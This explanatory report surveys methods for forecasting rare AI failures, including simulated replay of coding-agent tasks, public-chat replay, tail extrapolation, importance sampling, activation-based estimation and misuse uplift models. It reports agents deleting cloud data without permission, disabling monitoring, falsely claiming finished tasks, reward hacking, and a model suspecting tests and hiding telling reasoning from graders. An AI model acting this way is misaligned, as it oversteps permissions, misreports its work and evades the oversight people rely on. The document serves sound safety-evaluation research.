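Williams and colleagues instead had another language model invent the response to each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original record of the task, so it could return the recorded result when a command was repeated. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from that time, use a database of past tool responses, and access some network services in read-only mode.

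Realism was tested by giving a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asking it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would produce. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in real use. The original record helps less when a new model takes a very different approach to the task, which may be when it does something unexpected.

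OpenAI has since used the method on newer agents. In July, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling a monitoring system, more often than GPT-5.5. When the company monitored real internal use, it found increases of similar size.

The next forecast, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), was more favourable. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each finished the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts (about one in 1,600) and 73 of Sol's (about one in 740). A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

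Astra may partly have been reacting to the simulation, though. Its reasoning suggested that it suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check misses any suspicion that a model leaves out of its reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra can control its written reasoning better than earlier models.

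OpenAI gives more weight to the realism test, because the original traffic came from several different models. In that test, the judge mistook the simulated ending for a real one 42.6% of the time. But the judge was Sol, so the result measures Sol's ability to spot a simulation, not Astra's. The flags are good evidence that Astra did better on these tasks, but weaker evidence that it would do better by the same margin in real use.

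### Public conversations and outside auditors

Only developers have recent private traffic. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. Using WildChat to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

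*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but with a forecast of ten per 100,000, the actual rate could be anywhere from about one to 110 per 100,000. Replaying the old conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, although the models in the original conversations never behaved that way.

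Forecasts were much worse for six categories related to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors there at about 37 times those in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, but a few extreme cases may explain it. Poor forecasts for agents' work would be unsurprising anyway, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and few involve tools.

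Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error increased much more for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know how confident the model was.

The most practical use for auditors may be to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through each of 15 models from four developers, and used GPT-5.4 to judge which replies were misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to probe for serious misalignment. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both may simply be measuring general quality. They also warn that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed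 the order, but that doesn't rule out this bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

An auditor could therefore use public conversations to rank models and find their common faults. It is harder to show that a model meets a strict limit. Even 100,000 replies with no failures only support an upper bound of about three failures in 100,000, and that bound doesn't account for differences between WildChat and current use.

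### What replay leaves out

The ChatGPT forecasts exclude people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and access through other companies' software. People who want to hide what they are doing may well prefer some of these. If the excluded part made up 20% of use and had five times the failure rate of the rest, the overall rate would be 1.8 times the rate in the sampled part.

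Each replay also produces only one new reply, so it does not capture how a user would respond to the new model over a long conversation. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The comparison between GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations is also somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.4's conversations contain its own earlier replies, and using them changed the measured rates by a factor of at most about 2.5.

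A less visible weakness is that the same graders produce both the forecast and the result used to check it. Any failure they consistently miss is left out of both numbers, so the forecast can look accurate when both are too low. This matters most for deception, because the grader counts a statement as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. If a later model's reasoning stopped revealing this, the forecast and the measured rate would fall together, even if the model deceived people as often as before. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is already less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

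Finally, replay cannot measure failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a million replays. In OpenAI's experiments, the method could not be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service that sends a billion replies a day, a failure just below that threshold would happen almost 5,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately sample riskier conversations and correct for the bias. This would help only if the past conversations included some that could trigger the failure.

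## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A test of $n$ conversations with no failures gives an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate, however safe the system is. A developer who can grade only a million responses therefore cannot show a rate below three in a million by counting failures. Methods that can show lower rates with the same number of responses use more information than whether each response was harmful, and they rely on assumptions that counting does not need.

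Much of the information needed to estimate rare failures comes from each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it will produce a harmful answer. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 dangerous requests once each and the model refuses them all. This result is likely if every request has a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer. It is also likely if three of the requests have a one-in-50 chance, but a user who sent one of those three requests 50 times would probably get a harmful answer. Testers need to estimate each request's probability to distinguish these cases, because both would probably produce a count of zero failures.

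### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures elicitation probabilities for a small set of queries and uses the largest to forecast the results for a much larger set. It calls this the Gumbel-tail method, after a probability distribution that often describes the largest value in a sample.

The method first converts each elicitation probability $q(x)$ into a score,

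$$\psi(x) = -\log\big(-\log q(x)\big),$$

using natural logarithms. The score rises with $q$, from −2.63 at one in a million to −2.22 at one in 10,000 and 0.37 at one half. The tester then ranks the queries by score. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for the riskiest one in 1,000 and the tenth highest for the riskiest one in 100.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of all queries that score above $\psi$. For many distributions, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line once $\psi$ is high enough. The tester fits that line to the ten highest scores by least squares:

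$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The slope $a$ is negative. To forecast the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, the tester sets $S$ to $1/n$ and solves for $\psi$, then converts the result back into a probability:

$$\hat\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad \hat q(n) = \exp\big(-e^{-\hat\psi(n)}\big).$$

The first formula follows *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a later analysis of the method. Jones and colleagues print $b$ with the opposite sign, which must be a mistake because it contradicts the previous line of their derivation.

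For example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries produces a line on which one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then $a$ is about −5.68 and $b$ about −19.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log q$ by two-thirds. The forecast threshold is therefore 0.2% for one query in 10,000, 1.7% for one in 100,000 and 45% for one in a billion, even though the tester may not have seen any harmful responses.

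Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three kinds of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries, which shows how well the best attack would work. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful response if the system answers each of $n$ queries once, or $1 - \prod_i (1 - q(x_i))$. In the example, they come out very differently:

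| Measure | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk among 100,000 queries | 1.7% |
| Behaviour frequency, for queries that fail more than 10% of the time | 1 in 2.6 million |
| Aggregate risk over 100,000 queries | about 12% |

The aggregate risk is higher than the worst-query risk because many small chances add up.

A population-level limit restricts the average elicitation probability, which can also be estimated from the line. In the example, this average is about 1.3 in a million, and more than 90% of it comes from queries riskier than the one-in-1,000 threshold. Averaging the 1,000 measured probabilities would usually give a much lower figure, because the sample would contain few or none of those queries. As with the AILuminate benchmark, turning the average elicitation probability into a rate for the whole service would require knowing how often people send such queries.

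### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological hazards. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a particular piece of information. Jones and colleagues divided these into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, then compared each forecast with the actual result. They tested two Claude models and their versions from before safety training.

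Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were that accurate. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

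Some of the forecasts must have been very poor. Even if each of the 72% had been off by a factor of ten, the other 28% would have had to be off by a factor of about 3,000 on average for the overall average to be 50. The average difference between the forecast and actual probabilities was less than two percentage points, so most of the worst errors probably concerned very small probabilities, where they matter little.

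For safety, underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Its forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by an average factor of six or seven, compared with 2,000 or more for the bell curve. Its forecasts of aggregate risk were off by an average factor of about 20.

These experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating responses. But a real answer could give the same information in many other words. To account for this, Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword, a rough sign that a response gives useful instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.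 When a deployment query had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test query did, the forecast exceeded 50% three-quarters of the time.

The method also worked for behaviour that no user had tried to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business might give a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They then forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice under any of the prompts. The average error was five percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. However, a model may act differently in a real task than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

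The largest deployment sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test sets. A service with a billion conversations a day would be a million times larger than a test with 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues argue that this larger gap needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but small errors in the slope can have large effects at that distance. In the earlier example, the line fitted to ten noisy points multiplies $-\log q$ by two-thirds for each tenfold increase in queries, which implies that about one query in 2.4 billion fails more than half the time. The true multiplier could easily be 0.6, which would make the figure one in 120 million, or 0.75, which would make it about one in a trillion.

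The forecasts also assume that there is no distribution shift, and an attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption.

### Why the forecasts usually run high, and when they run low

Schwarzer and Niekum showed mathematically that the forecast is too high on average, even if the tail is a perfectly straight line. The errors arise because random scatter among the ten scores makes the fitted line too shallow, so it reaches any given rarity at too high a score. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast score would be the correct threshold for a deployment about eight times as large. If the true threshold for one query in 100,000 were 1.7%, as in the example, a typical forecast would be about 6%.

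This bias favours safety, and it fits with the finding that only 34% of the misuse forecasts were underestimates. But a developer cannot rely on it, because the forecast will usually be too low if the test sample misses a rare and much more dangerous type of query. Suppose that this type makes up a share $\epsilon$ of all queries. The chance that it is absent from $m$ test queries but present among $N$ deployment queries is

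$$(1-\epsilon)^m\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\big].$$

If one query in 10,000 is of the dangerous type, a test of 1,000 queries will miss it about 90% of the time, and a deployment of 100,000 is almost certain to include it. When the test misses it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and a line fitted to them can't predict how the dangerous type would score. A safety margin does not solve this, because the margin needed depends on how dangerous the missing type is, which the test did not measure.

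Real data also don't always have straight tails. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on WildChat, the public collection of conversations, by forecasting the highest score among 50,000 conversations from samples of 5,000. Forecasts of reply length and toxicity were too high on average. The toxicity scale, for instance, has a maximum, and a straight line continues past it. Forecasts of the text's total improbability according to a language model were too low. A correction that improves forecasts for one kind of failure may therefore worsen them for another.

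### Training a model to be easier to forecast

If the shape of the tail depends on the model, a developer can try to change it. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model to reduce the forecast error itself. At each step, they split a pool of tasks at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the ten highest test scores and compare its predictions with the highest deployment scores, then adjust the model to reduce

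$$\sum_j w_j\big(\hat\psi_j - \psi_{(j)}\big)^2,$$

where $\psi_{(j)}$ is the $j$th highest deployment score and $\hat\psi_j$ is its forecast. They choose the weights $w_j$ so that each order of magnitude in deployment size counts equally.

A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. This often happened with the simplest version of the method. Because the forecasts tended to be too high, training could make them more accurate by raising the actual risks. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any adjustment that would reduce the forecast error by making a task riskier. They also penalize changes to the model's other behaviour.

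One experiment on estimating rare failures used a password game. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, was given a one-word password, told never to reveal it, and then sent various prompts designed to extract it. About one prompt in 300 was of a type that worked much better than the rest. The test sets had 44 prompts and usually contained none of this type, while the deployment sets had 891 and usually contained a few.

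Training reduced the squared forecast error for the worst prompt by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training that simply discouraged leaks reduced it by less than a factor of 20. Both approaches made leaks extremely unlikely, but the ordinary training changed the model's behaviour on normal WildChat prompts more than 100 times as much as the first approach did.

The benefit was far smaller for a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Its error fell by a factor of about 1.4 across three training runs, partly because its forecasts were better to begin with. In a second experiment, a program had to cross small grids while avoiding traps. The new method and ordinary training reduced the forecast error about equally, by factors of 14 and 15. After a simple statistical correction to each set of forecasts, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

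The final evaluation in the password game used passwords that were new to the model, but no new types of attack. The training pool had included the rare, effective type, so the experiment shows that training can fix a known weakness that small samples tend to miss. It provides little evidence about types of attack the developer has never thought of.

### Importance sampling

The Gumbel-tail method starts from elicitation probabilities, and measuring a small one by ordinary sampling takes thousands of responses to a single query. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling, a technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

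Let $M(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to query $x$, and $A(y \mid x)$ the probability that the altered model does. If the grader $h$ returns 1 for a harmful response, the original model's elicitation probability is

$$q(x) = \sum_y M(y \mid x)\,h(x,y) = \sum_y A(y \mid x)\,\frac{M(y \mid x)}{A(y \mid x)}\,h(x,y).$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the altered model, in which each harmful response counts in proportion to $M/A$. A response that the altered model is 2,000 times more likely to give counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. If 200 of 1,000 altered responses are harmful and their average weight is 1/2,000, the estimate is

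$$\frac{200 \times 1/2{,}000}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

With 1,000 ordinary samples, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no harmful response at all.

Harmful responses remain rare if the model is altered too weakly, but a model altered too strongly may fail in ways that the original almost never would, and seldom give the harmful answers that the original is most likely to produce. Most runs would then underestimate the failure rate, and an occasional run would include one response with an enormous weight. Angell and colleagues limit this problem by keeping the altered model fairly close to the original, and by choosing the strength of the alteration with an automatic search on a subset of the queries.

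In one experiment, sampling 10,000 responses per query raised the share of queries answered harmfully at least once from 1.0% to 27.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. These results show why a method that needs fewer samples is necessary. Importance sampling gave similar estimates of the underlying probabilities with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

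The method was also tested on ordinary questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. It reduced the amount of sampling needed more for flattery, the rarer failure. This is encouraging because ordinary sampling requires the most samples when failures are rarest.

The smallest estimates are harder to trust. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples per query and left out queries for which those samples contained no failures. Their method also gave estimates far too low for 10,000 samples to confirm, including five in a trillion for one query to Phi-4. If the altered model gives no harmful responses in $n$ samples, the $3/n$ bound does not apply to the original model's failure rate, because the original may more often give a harmful response that the altered model seldom gives.

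Even an accurate estimate applies to only one wording of a query, and rewording can change the risk greatly. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 at about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. Estimating the rate for a whole service therefore requires estimates for many queries, chosen to reflect what people type.

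The researchers began to address this by rewording 309 queries 25 times each and dividing the 7,725 rewordings at random. They used 30% to forecast the chance that a sample from the other 70% would include a query above a given level of risk, and the forecasts were accurate. But because the division was random, almost every original query had rewordings in both groups. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can forecast risk from new wordings of familiar queries, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for new queries.

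This version of importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor who can only send messages cannot use it. The experiments covered single responses from models that do not write out their reasoning first. The method extends to longer conversations in principle, but the tester would need a realistic model of how users reply.

### Other ways to need fewer samples

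In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri report a larger reduction in the number of sampled responses needed. They also use a less safe version of the model, but they measure how the failure rate changes as they shift from that version to the original. At each step of writing a response, they blend the two models' scores for every possible next token. A setting $\alpha$ controls the blend, from 0 (the less safe version) to 1 (the original).

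In experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rose, once the rate was below 50%. If a blend gives harmful answers 10% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7, the line predicts a rate of one in a million for the original model, at $\alpha = 1$. A tester can measure the first three rates with a few thousand samples.

The figure of 30 times fewer samples comes from a test of ranking. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100, then separated those it answered at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answered. They scored each method by how often it ranked a prompt from the first group above one from the second. The new method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. This does not show that its estimates of the rates were 30 times more efficient,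 because a method could rank every prompt correctly and still give rates that are all ten times too low.

The comparison with importance sampling is not quite fair either. The new method clearly beat it, but Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the less safe model and do not describe searching for a better one. Angell and colleagues found that such a search made a large difference to accuracy. The two methods also fail in different ways. With enough samples, importance sampling converges on the correct probability, provided that the altered model can produce every response the original can. But if the line bends before it reaches the original model, the extrapolation will stay wrong however many samples the tester takes.

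Much rarer events can be studied in some settings. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts techniques that physicists and chemists use to simulate rare events. It used eight million generated texts to study outputs estimated to occur once in 100 trillion samples. Ordinary sampling would need about 12 million times as many texts to expect a single example. According to Angell and colleagues, however, the experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories. Readability is easy to calculate for any text, but a grader of harmful answers can make mistakes, and a search for high scores may find many of those mistakes.

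### Estimating risk from a network's internals

All of these methods need examples of the failure or something close to it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the probability of a failure even when nobody can find an input that causes it. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the example of an AI engineering assistant that should never suggest an action likely to cause large-scale harm.

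The proposal starts with a catastrophe detector $C$, a second system that examines each suggested action and returns 1 if it would be catastrophic. The quantity to estimate is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big],$$

where $D$ is a chosen distribution of project descriptions. ARC suggests that a weaker but trusted model could act as the detector. It would have more time to study each action than the assistant had to produce it, could question the assistant, and would flag anything it did not understand. This might still fail if a more capable assistant found harmful actions that the detector could never recognize. False alarms could also outnumber real catastrophes, as they can with any grader of rare events.

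To estimate the probability without finding a failure, ARC would analyse the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when 20 features of an action are all extreme, and each is extreme for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. Random search could not find such an input, but ordinary samples are enough to measure how often each feature is extreme.

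A more general version works through the network one layer at a time. It starts with a simple distribution over the inputs, such as a bell curve with a certain mean and spread. It calculates how the first layer changes that distribution, approximates the result with another bell curve, and repeats this for every layer. If the detector is also a neural network, it forms the last few layers, and the final distribution gives the probability that the detector returns 1.

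Later in 2024, ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared some simple methods of this kind with importance sampling, using small language models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token when its inputs came from a known random distribution. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

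Two of the methods used importance sampling. They changed the distribution of inputs to make the token more likely, whereas Angell and colleagues change the model and keep the query fixed. The other two extrapolated from activations. The better of these split the network's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treated them as independent, and combined every first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples yielded more than four billion artificial ones.

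Both importance sampling methods clearly beat both activation methods overall, though the order varied somewhat between types of input. The activation method that recombined activations came third. The other, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, came last and was barely better than giving the same estimate every time.

ARC still prefers to develop the activation methods, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an example to reweight. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work backwards from an output to an input. Finding an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output is practically impossible, but if the function behaves like a random one, the probability of that output is easily estimated as $2^{-256}$. Estimation can therefore be easier than search,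 though a language model's failures may not have such a convenient structure.

The experiments were also far from realistic. The tokens in each input were statistically independent, unlike the words in a sentence. Each failure was a single token that a developer could easily block with a filter, whereas the failures that matter usually involve long answers or a series of actions.

ARC describes a basic flaw in the layer-by-layer approach. A network's first layer might compute some complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and its second layer might compute the same property again and return 1 if the two answers agree. The answers always agree, so the network always returns 1. But an analysis that treats them as independent coin flips puts the probability of returning 1 at one half. To avoid this error, the method would have to account for both layers performing the same calculation.

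Features can also be correlated because of the people who write the messages, and studying the model alone might never reveal this. Suppose two features are each extreme in one message out of 1,000. If they were independent, both would be extreme in one message out of a million. But if angry users tend to produce both at once, the true figure could be as high as one in 1,000.

Accurate estimation is also infeasible in general. For an arbitrary function that a computer can evaluate quickly, estimating the average accurately is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. ARC therefore aims only for an estimate good enough to detect that a model would sometimes cause harm on purpose. It argues that this would be enough because catastrophic actions are complicated, so a model is unlikely to take one by accident. It also argues that the information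 that made the model behave this way must have been available during training, and it hopes to build up an estimate alongside training, using the same information.

Even then, the estimate would depend on the chosen distribution of inputs, and it could miss a model that fails only in response to a trigger the testers cannot produce. It could still be useful in training, where a developer could adjust the model to lower the estimate. This could work even if the estimate was wrong by a factor of 1,000, as long as it usually rose and fell with the real risk. Showing that a service meets a limit of one in ten million would require a much more accurate estimate.

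## Limiting how much a system helps people who intend harm

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million conversations a day, and over a year ten people use it to plan attacks meant to kill many people. Each of them gets 1,000 harmful answers. If nobody else gets any, the service has 10,000 failures in about 183 billion conversations, or one in 18 million. It meets a limit of one failure in ten million conversations, even though it gave all ten attackers everything they asked for.

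A second service of the same size tells a million people how to open a cheap padlock, which they could have learned from a video in a minute. Its failure rate is one in 183,000, about 55 times the limit, but it has added almost no harm.

A harmful-output rate leaves out how much damage an attacker could do, what else the attacker could have used, and how long the attacker would keep trying. An Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), shows that even very good answers may add little. People with little training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Depending on the field, experts rated the instruction in 19% to 69% of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level or better. A count of expert-level answers would have raised concern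 in all four fields, but the model improved the plans enough to meet the study's test for material uplift only in the radiological field.

### A model of uplift

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could estimate uplift as a number. Their example concerns novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. The model needs these inputs:

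| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a$ | expected number of attempts a year |
| $D$ | expected damage from each successful attempt |
| $f_T(t)$ | distribution of the time $t$ that people put into an attempt |
| $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ | chance of success after time $t$ with no assistant |
| $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ | the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards |
| $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ | the same chance with an assistant that has safeguards |

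The expected harm in each case is the number of attempts times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over the time people spend. Uplift is the difference between the harm with the protected assistant and the harm with none:

$$R_i = aD\int_0^\infty p_i(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt, \qquad U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}.$$

The paper's printed formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ contains $p_{\text{pre}}$. That must be a slip, because the paper's own definitions require $p_{\text{none}}$.

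The model treats safeguards as a delay. Someone who makes $Q$ requests a month to an unprotected assistant has made $r$ requests after $r/Q$ months. If getting those $r$ answers from the protected assistant takes an extra $E(r)$ months, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q).$$

The attacker makes the same progress but reaches each point later, and some attackers give up first.

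To measure the delay, the developer hires a red team, a group of people who try to get answers to a set of harmful requests despite the safeguards. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is compared with what the assistant would have given without safeguards. The developer records how long the team takes, and adds time whenever the real service would have banned a member's account. Clymer and colleagues want red-team members to be better than most novices at getting past safeguards, to earn large payments for succeeding, and to own no shares in the company.

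### An example with invented numbers

Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people. Four in five attackers give up after five months, and the rest give up after ten. With no assistant, the chance of success after $t$ months is $t^2/100{,}000$, or 0.1% after ten months. An assistant without safeguards makes success ten times as likely, at $t^2/10{,}000$. Safeguards double the time needed for the same progress, so the chance becomes $(t/2)^2/10{,}000$.

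The average of $t^2$ is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 100 = 40. Expected deaths are therefore 4 a year with no assistant, 40 with the unprotected assistant and 10 with the protected one. The uplift is 36 deaths a year without safeguards and 6 with them. If the limit were 20 deaths a year, the figure used earlier as one model's budget for violence, the developer could release the protected assistant but not the unprotected one.

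Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Uplift of the protected assistant, in deaths a year |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Ten times as many attempts | 60 |
| Ten times as many deaths per success | 60 |
| Attackers persist twice as long | 24 |
| Success is twice as likely with no assistant | 2 |
| Success is twice as likely with the unprotected assistant | 16 |
| Safeguards triple the time needed instead of doubling it | 0.4 |

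An error in the number of attempts or the damage per success changes the estimate of added harm by the same factor. An error in the chance of success with or without AI can change the estimate by a larger factor, because uplift is the difference between those two chances. For example, if AI raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 5%, the uplift is 3 percentage points. If the attacker's alternatives to AI already gave a 4% chance, the uplift would be only 1 point, which is two-thirds less.

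The formula can also give a negative uplift. If safeguards quadrupled the time needed, expected deaths under the model would be 2.5 a year with the assistant and 4 without it. But an attacker would presumably stop using an assistant that slow, so a careful developer would treat the uplift as zero. The original example would give −30, meaning 30 fewer expected deaths a year with the assistant, if it used the success curve printed in the paper for the no-assistant case.

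In their model, Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They also assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and benefit from only a fixed number of answers a day. They accept that some of their assumptions are false but think all of them can be made conservative.

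Entering a cautiously high number of attempts into the model can understate the uplift. Suppose a capable assistant leads ten more people to try, so that there are 20 attempts a year with it and ten without it. Expected deaths rise to 20 with the protected assistant, compared with 4 without it, so the uplift is 16. A developer who simply entered 20 attempts would get an uplift of 12, because the model would also apply that number to the world without the assistant, doubling expected deaths there to 8.

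### If the safeguards suddenly fail

After release, many more people look for weaknesses in the safeguards than any red team could include. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulated a deployment in which attempts to cause harm begin at random times and the safeguards suddenly stop working. From then on, every attacker advances as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant, and those partway through an attempt keep their progress.

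Because attempts take months, the risk rises gradually. In the simulation, it passed the acceptable level three months after the safeguards failed. The developer in the example promises to fix the problem within one month of seeing the risk rise towards that level, if necessary by restricting access to the assistant. The developer would therefore have about two months to notice the rise.

The one-month period is arbitrary, as Clymer and colleagues say, and it would be far too long if an attacker could do great harm within days. The simulation also assumes that news of the failure does not attract more attackers. And a developer can restrict access only to a model it still controls, not to one whose weights anyone can download.

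The researchers combine the model, the tests and the promised response into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its four main claims are that the assistant could add too much risk only by helping novices in one particular way, that the tests do not overestimate how well the safeguards work, that the developer will respond in time, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

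Red-team results directly support some of the example's claims. Others rest on "expert assessment", including the claims that the test requests are representative and that the model's inputs are conservative. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also think such a case would be difficult to make if a handful of answers could cause significant harm, since delaying each answer would then barely slow an attacker.

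### Trials of how much AI helps novices

Experiments can help estimate the success curves. Because researchers cannot let people carry out attacks, they give volunteers safe stand-in tasks or ask them for plans that nobody will act on, and compare volunteers who have AI with those who have only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The trial therefore compared the equivalents of $p_{\text{none}}$ and $p_{\text{pre}}$.

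Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

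The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The upper end of the interval, 2.62, is more informative. In the invented example, an unprotected assistant made success ten times as likely and added 36 deaths a year. If it made success only 2.62 times as likely, it would add about 6.5 deaths a year.

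That reassurance applies to models from mid-2025 and to people who already had a stocked laboratory. It may also depend on mistakes that newer models no longer make. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, of one task that began with planning on a computer and ended with work by hand. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had completed the planning but only 12 of them had succeeded in the laboratory, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

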